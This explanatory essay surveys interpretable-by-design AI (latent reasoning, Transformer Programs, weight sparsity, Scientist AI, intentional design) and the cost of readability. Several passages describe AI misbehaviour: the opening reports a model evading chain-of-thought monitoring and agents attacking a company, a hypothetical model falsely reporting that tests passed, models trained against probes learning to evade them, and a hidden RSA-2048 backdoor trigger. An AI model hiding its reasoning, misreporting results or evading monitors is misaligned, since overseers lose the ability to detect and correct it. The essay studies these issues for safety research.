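An incomplete record can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. An analyst quoted in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (2026) said that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

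This record has since become less useful in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical document, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

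OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Better behaviour makes it less likely that there is misbehaviour to find, but the improvement is harder to verify when a model is less monitorable. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

One safeguard is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders used in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards good results. Suppose a model writes "the tests fail, so I will say they passed" and then does so. A grader that is shown this sentence will give a low score. Training may then make the model more honest, or it may only make the model write such sentences less often. If the grader is given only the result, training puts no direct pressure on the text. Some indirect pressure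 remains because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning.

OpenAI normally hides the chain of thought from graders, but some graders saw it during the training of recent models. Redwood Research examined this lapse in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that it had not damaged monitorability. The episode shows that a readable intermediate step can depend on details of training that nobody outside the company can see.

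### Reasoning in vectors

A token can hold far less information than a hidden state. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits (2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072), while a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 32,768 bits, though not all of that is useful information. An ordinary model discards the final hidden state after choosing each token, so it must either write out its intermediate results or compute them again.

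*Latent reasoning* feeds the vector back instead. In the COCONUT method of Hao and colleagues (2024), the final hidden state becomes the next input and the model writes no token during those steps. Wang and colleagues keep the token and add the vector. If *h* is the last hidden state and *e* is the vector for the token just written, the next input is

(W<sup>H</sup>h) ∗ σ(W<sup>G</sup>e),

where W<sup>H</sup> and W<sup>G</sup> are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ∗ multiplies matching coordinates. The token therefore acts as a set of dimmers on the vector.

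Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The new models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while using less than 1% more arithmetic per token. They also often wrote shorter reasoning. Training is harder because each input depends on the previous output, so the computer can no longer process a whole text in one parallel pass. The researchers therefore trained normally for most of the run and added repeated passes near the end.

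This design still produces fluent text, but the text is no longer a bottleneck. Wang and colleagues point out that their method doesn't lengthen the total chain of computation in the limit, since an ordinary model also builds each step on the last. What changes is that the chain no longer has to go through words. Sheffield and colleagues give a formula for the opaque depth of an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens:

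depth ≈ L × (4 log<sub>2</sub> d + log<sub>2</sub> S + 17),

rounding the logarithms up. They count operations differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The table applies the formula to an invented model with 60 layers, *d* = 8,192 and *S* = 131,072.

| Design | Opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5,160 |
| The same, with hidden states twice as wide | 5,400 |
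| The same, with all layers run twice per token | 10,320 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

The third row describes a *looped* transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once before writing a token. Kahn reports that OpenAI used this technique in part of Astra. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka considers the alarm overblown and gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice. It works like a 44-layer model and does as much arithmetic, but uses less memory because it stores the weights of only 22 layers.

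OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Its concern is that a developer might easily raise the number of loops after training, whereas adding layers means training a deeper model. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, and that the cause of its lower monitorability is unclear.

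### Answers computed by a program

A stricter design computes the answer by running the written steps. Young describes one such method, *Faithful CoT* by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a program and an ordinary interpreter or solver runs it. For "a shop buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 break", the program might be `eggs = 3 * 12 - 5`. The interpreter outputs 31, and the model cannot change the result afterwards, so a reader can check how the answer was computed by reading the program.

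The translation remains opaque, however. The model could work out the sum internally and write `eggs = 31`, which runs correctly but doesn't show how the model reached 31. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. It is easy to spot in one line of arithmetic but harder to spot in a program full of constants. Lyu and colleagues built and tested the method for structured problems. Young notes that it does not extend to questions that nobody can translate into symbols, such as whether an essay is persuasive.

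### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, went further and made the network itself convertible into code. They restricted a transformer in three ways:

- The hidden state is a list of separate variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. Every attention head or feedforward unit reads a few chosen variables and writes its result to a new one, so nothing overwrites or overlaps.
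- An attention head follows a table that lists, for each value at the current position, the one value to look for elsewhere. It copies from a single matching position instead of averaging over many.
- A feedforward unit reads so few variables that a lookup table can list its output for every combination.

These choices are discrete, so they have no gradient. During training, the method represents each choice as a set of probabilities and gradually concentrates them on one option. Afterwards, it keeps the most likely option for each choice and prints the network as a Python program that computes the same function.

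One task was to read a sequence such as "a 1 b 2 a" and continue it with "1", the number that followed "a" earlier. A two-step program solves it. The first head copies each letter to the position after it, so the position holding "1" also records "a". The second head finds the position that records the current letter and copies the number there. A programmer can read these steps in the code, follow them with a debugger, and use formal proofs to check the program.

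Friedman and colleagues built and tested such networks on sorting and reversing short lists, counting repeated items, checking nested brackets, recognising names in news text and classifying sentences. On short inputs, the programs solved most of the list and bracket tasks almost perfectly, but did much worse at sorting items by frequency. Accuracy fell as lists and vocabularies grew, partly because discrete choices are hard to optimise.

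The programs also became harder to read. The vocabulary of ordinary text is too large to give each word its own value, so the network learns a few categories to describe words. The code is exact, but a line that tests whether a variable equals 14 means little until someone works out which words belong to category 14, so the naming problem returns with natural language. Nobody has turned the method into a general-purpose language model.

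### Building a system from small steps

Several groups have proposed getting strong performance by combining many weak steps that people can check. The research organisation Ought called its version *factored cognition*. A system splits a question into smaller questions, gives each to a separate model call with only the information required to answer it, and combines the written answers. Because no call is given the whole problem, information has to pass between calls as text. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, cited by Young, found that decomposing questions made the stated reasoning more faithful, which is some evidence that this works.

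Meyerson and colleagues (2025) built an extreme case in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each model call chose one move, and the system sampled calls until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes, *k*. If a call is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the vote goes wrong with probability

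(1 − p)<sup>k</sup> / ( p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> ).

With *p* = 0.999, a million single calls would almost certainly include about a thousand mistakes. With *k* = 3, each vote fails about once in a billion times, and the chance of any error in the whole run is about 0.1%. The figures for *k* = 3 assume that errors are independent, which is false if the model makes the same mistake every time.

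The system completed the puzzle, and a simple program could check every move. But the researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt, so the model didn't have to work out how to divide the problem. For a task such as designing a drug, deciding how to divide the problem may be the hardest part, and an opaque model would probably have to do it.

*Cognitive Emulation* is a 2023 proposal by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture to build systems from components that reason in ways people can follow, leaving as little as possible to unexplained behaviour in a large network. Their post did not describe a working system. The main argument for the approach is that human organisations already do difficult work through written plans, reports and reviews. One objection is that much expert skill is never written down, and that a system restricted to explicit steps may perform worse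 than one without that restriction.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), proposes a system whose intermediate variables are explicit hypotheses. This *Scientist AI* would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that account for the data and estimate how probable each is. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

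P(answer | question, data) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data).

The pneumonia records that misled earlier models show how this might help. One theory is that asthma protects patients, and another is that patients with asthma survive because they get intensive care sooner. Suppose the data and background knowledge give these theories probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If the first theory implies a 90% chance that a patient with asthma will be safe at home and the second implies 10%, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A doctor could read both theories, see which one affects the answer more, and dispute the probabilities assigned to them.

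Bengio and colleagues also want the system to distinguish a claim from the fact that someone made it. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including text by people who are mistaken or lying. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true. A more immediate use would be as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the probability is too high.

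The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to pursue it. Some components already exist. Hu, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained language models to sample different lines of reasoning in proportion to their probability given a question and its answer, and tested this on small tasks. Nobody could list every theory about a realistic question, so the full system would need neural networks to propose the theories and estimate their weights, and those networks would be as hard to read as any other. The system would be designed to use the statements in computing its answer. Researchers would still need to test whether the networks use a sentence to mean what a person takes it to mean, just as they do for the label on a concept.

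## The capability cost and the prospects at frontier scale

A readable design restricts a network's internal computation, which usually reduces the model's capability or increases the compute it needs. This is the *interpretability tax*. Reported figures range from almost nothing to a thousandfold, partly because the designs make very different amounts of the network readable and partly because researchers measure the tax in different ways.

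### Three ways to state the tax

- *Worse results at equal compute.* A developer trains a readable model and an ordinary one on the same budget and compares their scores.
- *More compute for equal results.* She asks how much larger the readable model's budget must be for it to catch up.
- *A changed rate of improvement.* She trains both kinds at several sizes and checks whether the gap widens or narrows.

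The same capability gap can look small when measured in loss and large when measured in compute. For example, if an ordinary model's pretraining loss is proportional to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is training compute, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%.

| Readable model's loss at equal compute | Compute needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1.2 times |
| 2% higher | 1.5 times |
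| 5% higher | 2.7 times |
| 26% higher | 100 times |
| 41% higher | 1,000 times |

The third measure matters most for predictions about large models. If the readable model's loss falls as C<sup>−0.045</sup> instead, the ratio of its compute to that of an equally good conventional model doubles with every thousandfold increase in its budget. A design that needs no extra compute in a small test would need four times as much after a millionfold increase. With an exponent of −0.055, the ratio would halve with every thousandfold increase.

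Most studies report the first measure because it needs only one model of each kind. Scaling tests take more compute. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran some in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, using models in which every activation entering a matrix multiplication is sparse. The gap between these models and dense ones narrowed as the models grew, widened at an accelerating rate as sparsity rose, and hardly depended on the amount of training text. This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the models to run efficiently, not to be readable. The result also does not show that the gap narrows when most *weights*, rather than activations, are zero.

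### What each kind of readability has cost

| Method | Model | Reported cost | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive curves | Health survey data | Score of 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best alternative | The whole computation |
| Joint concept bottleneck | Image network for birds | 3.7 points less accurate than an ordinary network trained on the same labels | Named concepts, which can leak |
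| Yes-or-no concepts predicted in turn | Image network for birds | 1 point less accurate than the best soft bottleneck, and five times the training time | Named concepts with less room for leakage |
| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | 8 billion parameters | 4% of the parameters go to the layer | The concepts behind each word |
| Very many experts (Monet, vertical) | 4.1 billion parameters | 0.9 points lower on benchmarks, with 8% more parameters | Some experts tied to one subject |
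| Sparse experts (MoE-X) | 180 and 555 million parameters per token | Perplexity 5% higher and 4% lower than an ordinary mixture's | Fewer active neurons to examine |
| Few active neurons | Five layers | Layers 2.3 times as wide for the same loss | Neurons that are easier to describe |
| Sparse attention after training | 7 billion parameters | Loss 2% higher | Where information moves between tokens |
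| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Individual connections |

The methods in the table can't be ranked by how much capability they give up, because bird-classification accuracy and language-modeling loss have no common unit. Among the language models, the designs that give up little capability leave most of the computation opaque, and the one that exposes individual connections gives up by far the most. Additive models avoid this tradeoff only because their inputs already have meanings.

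The small figures also understate the drop in capability. Under the illustrative law above, a 2% rise in loss is equivalent to losing about a third of the training compute. Several of the benchmarks were too hard for the models tested, and when an ordinary model scores not far above chance, an interpretable one cannot score much lower.

### Why weight sparsity is so expensive

Leo Gao and colleagues report that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Most of this gap exists because the hardware does not skip zeros.

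A graphics processor does most of its arithmetic in *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On an H100 chip they can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A block can be up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of that size contains about 33 of them. Almost every block therefore contains some nonzero weights, so the chip has to load and multiply every block, and about 999 in 1,000 of its multiplications involve a zero.

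The chip's slower, general-purpose circuits can handle weights one at a time. The OpenAI team found that these circuits become faster than the tensor cores once fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. If their running time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, they would be about ten times faster than the tensor cores when 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, which would recover only part of the loss. Chips also support a regular pattern with at least two zeros in every group of four weights. This pattern can at most double the speed, and the team's speedup was smaller than that.

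A chip designed for sparse models would do better, but it would need wiring to carry each weight from memory to its own multiplier, and that wiring would take up space that a chip for dense models uses for more multipliers. Leo Gao and colleagues therefore think models of this kind cannot match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

A further problem with training is that the gradients stay dense. At each step, every layer needs three large multiplications to compute its output, carry the error back to its input, and work out how each weight should change. The first two use the weight matrix and could in principle skip its zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices and has to cover every weight, because any weight now at zero might grow enough to replace a nonzero one. If the three take equal time, reducing the first two to no time would speed up training only threefold. One possible remedy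 is to look for replacement weights only once in many steps.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, also keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and discarding most of these averages made training worse. The models also start dense, and weights are steadily set to zero over the first half of training, so about a quarter of the weights are nonzero on average over the whole run. Even a chip that exploited sparsity perfectly would therefore cut the work by only a factor of four. For the largest and sparsest models, the team extended this gradual reduction to 80% of training, which raises the average to about 40%.

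Many neurons also go *dead*, meaning they stop responding to any input. A dead neuron takes up compute without improving predictions, and it receives no gradient that could revive it. The team tried to prevent this by guaranteeing each neuron at least four nonzero weights, but doing so raised the loss.

Leo Gao has since called the 100–1,000 figure quite pessimistic, because the team was trying to make the method work at all and put little effort into efficiency. He thinks the figure can be reduced a lot but doubts that the method will ever match the best training methods. His view seems fair, because better software could deal with much of the waste in training, such as dead neurons and dense averages, but the overhead of moving scattered weights around a chip would remain.

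### What a frontier budget would buy

Suppose a developer can use 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations for one training run. If a sparse model needs 100 times as much compute as an equally capable dense model, the run will produce a sparse model as capable as a dense model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the equivalent dense model would use only 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

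| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Dense equivalent of the sparse run, ratio of 1,000 | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Dense equivalent of the sparse run, ratio of 100 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimated | about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The full budget spent on a dense model | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The sparse model would fall between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, a sparse model with a ratio of *r* would be (log *r* / log 5) years behind, which is 2.9 years for a ratio of 100 and 4.3 years for 1,000. These comparisons cover only compute. A dense model trained today with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would be better than GPT-3 because data and methods have improved, and a sparse model would benefit from any of these improvements that do not rely on density.

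OpenAI's researchers do not expect to use the method directly for frontier models. In their announcement, Leo Gao and colleagues say they aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which they think could greatly help in developing a theory of cognition. At 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, training it would take 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is more than GPT-4's estimated total but within the budget above. The model could be worth the money as a scientific instrument, but it would make little sense as a product because every answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model's.

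All of this assumes that a ratio measured on small models also holds for large ones. An eight-layer model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has about 400 million weights, counting the zeros. Training it for one pass through the team's 35 billion tokens takes roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The frontier budget is about 5 million times larger, so even a slow drift in the ratio would matter. The table shows the effect of the ratio doubling or halving with each thousandfold increase in compute.

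| Ratio as compute grows | Ratio at the full budget | Dense equivalent, in operations | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.9–4.3 |
| Doubles per thousandfold | 470–4,700 | 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.8–5.3 |
| Halves per thousandfold | 21–210 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.9–3.3 |

The most favourable case reaches roughly GPT-4's estimated compute, and the least favourable falls below GPT-3's. No published measurement shows which row is closest to the truth. The calculation also assumes that the large model would stay readable, which nobody has shown for models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

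Reading the model would also take a lot of work. A person who spent one second on each of a billion nonzero weights, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 139 years. Leo Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated tools to make sense of them.

### The case that readable models will not compete

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, only for general methods to outperform them by making better use of growing computing power. Concept bottlenecks fit this pattern, since networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon outperformed the 2009 versions. Requiring most weights to be zero, however, builds in no human knowledge of the subject, and it takes extra compute mainly because it suits the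 hardware badly. Sutton's argument therefore counts more against fixed lists of concepts than against sparsity.

Christopher Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher, wrote in a comment under evhub's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) that "principled model design", meaning designing models from an understanding of how they work, would need a lot of progress to compete seriously with ordinary machine learning and automated architecture search. He found this partly reassuring, because he expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it sped up the development of more capable systems.

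Competition makes even a small loss of efficiency matter. If compute grows fivefold a year, a design that needs 10% more of it sets its developer back about three weeks, and one that needs twice as much sets her back about five months. A three-week delay may be tolerable, but higher running costs last longer. A developer pays for training once and for running the model on every query, so a rival whose model costs half as much to run can undercut her for as long as both are on sale. Losing customers also leaves her less money for the next training run. In the discussion under his post, evhub concluded that developers may take the fastest route whatever its risks, in which case safety research helps most when it makes that route safer.

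### Do human categories fit?

A more basic objection is that designers cannot simply choose the categories a network uses. A network predicts well to the extent that its internal variables match regularities in the world, and those regularities may not correspond to existing words or to forms people find easy to read. If a designer imposes the wrong categories, the model will probably either predict badly or learn to bypass the restriction, as it does when a score labelled "red wing" comes to encode the species.

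Critics add that trial and error is a poor way to find the right categories. A design involves hundreds of choices about what should be sparse, how strongly and in which layers. If the trained network is hard to interpret, the designer learns that something was wrong but not which choice to change. Decision trees are a discouraging precedent. A single tree is readable but often predicts poorly, and averaging hundreds of trees into a random forest improves the predictions but makes the model unreadable.

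A biologist who spent months making a DNA language model more readable ran into this problem. Two proteins that switch bacterial genes on and off each bind to a palindromic pattern of 22 DNA letters, and the biologist hoped to find one neuron for each pattern. The model had learned the patterns, but it represented them with groups of neurons that were each active at a single position. Many neurons were easy to interpret after training, but the biologist could not have predicted what they would represent. A designer who had reserved one neuron for each pattern would have forced the model to use a different representation from the one it learned.

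Leo Gao answers that the evidence rules out the strongest version of this argument. If a designer had to get nearly everything right before seeing any benefit, crude constraints such as sparsity would achieve nothing. He thinks the features that sparse autoencoders find are imperfect but closer to the right categories than neurons are, and that sparse connections help further. Researchers can then keep adding constraints and checking whether the model becomes easier to understand.

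His reply is reasonable, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Sparse autoencoders scored little better than versions restricted to random directions, and pruned circuits can give an inaccurate picture of the model they come from. The test of single weights is stronger evidence because it favoured sparse models without relying on pruning.

The objection also assumes that human categories are fixed. Olah said that even ordinary vision models use concepts that were unfamiliar to him, and that he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying them. He supposed that the Go program AlphaGo had concepts no human player anticipated. He hoped people could learn such concepts with effort, though he expected the effort to grow as models moved further beyond human ability. If he is right, the mismatch is a serious problem for designs that rely on concept lists written in advance, but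 less so for designs that let people name the parts afterwards.

Where the categories do fit, the loss of capability can disappear, as it did for the knee x-rays, whose concepts came from a list that radiologists already used. No such list exists for most of what a general-purpose language model learns.

### What could make the tax worth paying

Some interpretable designs also save money. Mixtures of experts are already popular for that reason, and sparse activations reduce both arithmetic and memory traffic when a model runs. A developer could adopt either just to lower running costs and get slightly more readable neurons as a by-product. Leo Gao and colleagues hope to combine weight sparsity with mixtures of experts, partly to reduce the cost and partly because using only some of the weights on each input may leave less room for superposition.

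Readable models may also be easier to debug, as Rudin's work on manhole fires suggested. Olah's best neural network example in 2019 was an investigation of why image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns. The researchers traced the patterns to an operation that enlarges images, in which some pixels receive more overlapping contributions than others. Olah noted that this work helped less with benchmark scores than with getting models to do what people intended. Leo Gao doubts that even a complete understanding of a GPT model would make training much more efficient, because the same effort spent on ordinary engineering would achieve more. Easier debugging is therefore more likely to improve reliability than to close the compute gap.

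Some customers may pay for a model they can check. IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs* describes drugmakers as reluctant to risk millions on a molecule without knowing why a model favours it. Michal Rosen-Zvi, a research director at IBM, says in the article that models designed for interpretability are often less powerful than opaque ones, but that the extra effort is worthwhile in biology, where mistakes are expensive. IBM has an interest in this claim because it uses the argument to promote its own biomedical models. The article's main example is a sparse autoencoder applied to an already trained protein model, which suggests that post-hoc tools could satisfy much of the demand. Regulated users would favour interpretable architectures more strongly if their regulators required faithful explanations and could distinguish them from plausible ones.

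### Shaping training instead of the architecture

A developer can also leave the network dense and use interpretability tools to control what it learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this *intentional design*. The company argues that developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, with no way to steer the model during training. Goodfire says it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

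Its introductory example is a text that solves simple arithmetic problems in the speech of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder. For each feature *j*, it computes

score<sub>j</sub> = average over positions *t* of a<sub>j,t</sub> (d<sub>j</sub> · g<sub>t</sub>),

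where a<sub>j,t</sub> is how active the feature is, d<sub>j</sub> is its direction in the hidden state and g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at that position. The table shows one position with invented numbers.

| Feature | Activation | Dot product with gradient | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Learn |
| Pirate speech | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | Block |
| Encouraging tone | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Block |

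The features are labeled in ordinary language, so a user can write "stop talking like a pirate" and a program can find the changes to block. Goodfire imagines a language model choosing which changes to block for every training example by following a written set of principles. Goodfire expects most of the early benefits in post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text, because the network has formed most of its internal structure by then.

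Blocking a change is harder than finding it. If a developer only removes the pirate direction from the gradient, the network learns the style through other directions. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to evade detection while keeping the behaviour. Goodfire reports a way to avoid this in its work on *hallucinations*, or invented facts. A probe detects signs of hallucination in the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, so training cannot change the states the probe reads. In the company's own results, which cover only this behaviour, the method reduced hallucinations and kept working through billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

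Intentional design avoids most of the performance penalty because the finished model runs like any other dense network. Goodfire also considers the approach consistent with Sutton's argument, since it adds computation to training rather than writing human rules into the network. But the finished model is not interpretable by construction. The labelled features belong to a separate autoencoder, and changes to anything the autoencoder misses would go unnoticed. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, autoencoders missed most of the true features.

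Using interpretability tools in training can also weaken them as an independent check, because a model trained against a tool may appear better under that tool than it is. Goodfire acknowledges this problem and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This would help only if the two sets have different weaknesses, and two methods that both assume features are directions in the hidden state could miss the same thing.

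### What the leading laboratories have built

No leading laboratory appears to have trained a flagship model to be interpretable by construction, though developers disclose too little about their architectures for outsiders to be sure. OpenAI's sparse transformers and Anthropic's SoLU models were research projects. Steerling-8B, a serious attempt at an interpretable language model for practical use, came from a small company.

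Research priorities also favour other work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes six orientations in research on the mechanisms of networks, including attempts at complete understanding, studies of how models learn, and automated analysis. Building readable models is not among them, and the survey covers such designs only in part of a chapter on extracting features. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted substantially over the past year from its main focus of completely understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of incidents and detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

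Part of the reason is that flagship models are becoming harder to read. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is responding by improving tools that inspect the activations of ordinary models. This is understandable when the models are already in use and a readable replacement might be years behind, but it doesn't show how the capability loss in most readable designs would change with size. A laboratory could find out without building a flagship model by training matched series of readable and dense models at several sizes and comparing how fast each series improves as size increases.

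## What a readable model would let its builders guarantee before deployment

A readable model can be worth building even if it is much less capable, provided its builders can learn something from reading it that they cannot learn from testing. The case is strongest for a system so powerful that nobody could undo its first serious failure, because its builders need evidence that it is safe before it acts. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly argues that, for some aspects of the design, developers will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

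Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in *an analytic perspective on ai alignment* with the alternative of starting with weaker systems and fixing problems as they appear while gradually increasing power. However slowly developers go, there is a first time they use a system of a given power, and he thinks serious problems could appear suddenly from one level to the next. He offers this as a possibility, but developers who rely on gradual scaling are assuming it won't happen.

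### What testing leaves open

If a system passes *N* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. After a million clean tests, that limit is three in a million, so a system that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will encounter. Filan doubts that they can be, because people may change their behaviour to exploit the system, and the system's own actions affect which situations it encounters.

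One of his examples is a hypothetical system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors, which nobody knows, of a published 617-digit number called RSA-2048. Testers can't trigger the bad behaviour because they can't produce the input. But someone who doesn't know the factors could still read the system as code and find the line that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048.

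Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that tests are especially unreliable for detecting deceit. He compares them to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

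### Four steps from reading to a guarantee

Reading improves on testing only if it supports a conclusion about inputs that nobody has tried. That takes four steps:

1. *Parts*: people understand every part that can affect the behaviour in question.
2. *Composition*: they can work out what the parts do together.
3. *Specification*: they define the unsafe behaviour precisely enough to check for it.
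4. *Proof*: they show that it occurs on no relevant input.

Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that the additive model of pneumonia deaths never gives an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5 °C a risk below 5%. For such a patient, the baseline, age and fever terms add up to −0.847. If the lowest points of all the other curves and heat maps add up to −1.5 (an invented figure), the log-odds cannot fall below −2.347, so the risk cannot fall below 8.7%. This limit holds for every such patient, including those with combinations of symptoms that no hospital has recorded.

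The proof covers only the prediction, so it holds even if the asthma curve makes no medical sense. A model can therefore meet its specification and still be dangerous to use.

Other architectures complete fewer of the steps.

| Architecture | Parts | Composition | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule lists, additive curves | All | Simple | Easy if inputs have plain meanings | Often simple arithmetic |
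| Concept bottleneck | Concepts and final step | From concepts to answer | In terms of concepts | For concept values, not for photographs |
| Modular network | The subjects of some modules | Only with narrow interfaces | In terms of modules | That a deleted module contributes nothing |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Some neurons and weights | In small circuits | No general method | None so far |
| Program run by an interpreter | The program, but not the model that wrote it | Follows from the code | As for other software | Possible for some programs |

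In the earlier bird example, anyone can prove from the weights that a bird with "crest" and "black face" both set to 1 gets a 98% probability of being a cardinal, but there is no proof that the image network sets "crest" to 1 whenever a bird has a crest. A language model with a readable last layer has the same gap, because its labels may only look meaningful. An ordinary chain of thought guarantees even less, since the model can often reach its answer without it.

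### Defining what to rule out

The behaviours that people most want to rule out are hard to define. Filan wants developers to determine, before deployment, whether a system can cause human extinction and whether it might try. He distinguishes three kinds of definition. A *subjective* definition depends on an observer's beliefs, as in "an agent is something best predicted by assuming it has goals". A *performance-based* definition depends on what the system does once it is running, when it may already be dangerous. A guarantee needs the third kind, a *structural* definition, which uses only facts that people can easily check before running the system.

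An abstract idea such as temperature can have a checkable definition. Physicists define temperature through the relation between energy and entropy, and a thermometer gives almost exactly the same answer. Nobody has a comparable way to measure deception. Filan concedes that even "belief" and "optimisation" lack a satisfactory definition in terms of computation, and that perhaps none exists.

Narrower specifications are easier to write, but they often make interpretability unnecessary. For example, the rule "The system never sends data to an address outside this list" is precise, and ordinary software outside the network can enforce it. Readable models would add most where a rule about outputs is not enough, such as when a system gives honest-looking answers for dishonest reasons. These cases also have the least precise definitions.

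### Eighty-three years of reading

In 2018 Filan proposed a standard he called *mechanistic transparency*. Tools would translate a network into something like pseudocode that its developers could read without running it. Each named operation would break down into simpler ones, until a person could understand every piece with pen and paper within an hour. Putting the pieces back together would have to give the original network, or a close copy that developers would then deploy in its place.

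A sparse model with ten million nonzero weights is within the range that Leo Gao and colleagues could keep readable. At one minute per weight, one person would need about 167,000 hours to study them all, or 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. A hundred people could finish in ten months, which is expensive but possible. They would then know what each weight does by itself, but not how the weights work together.

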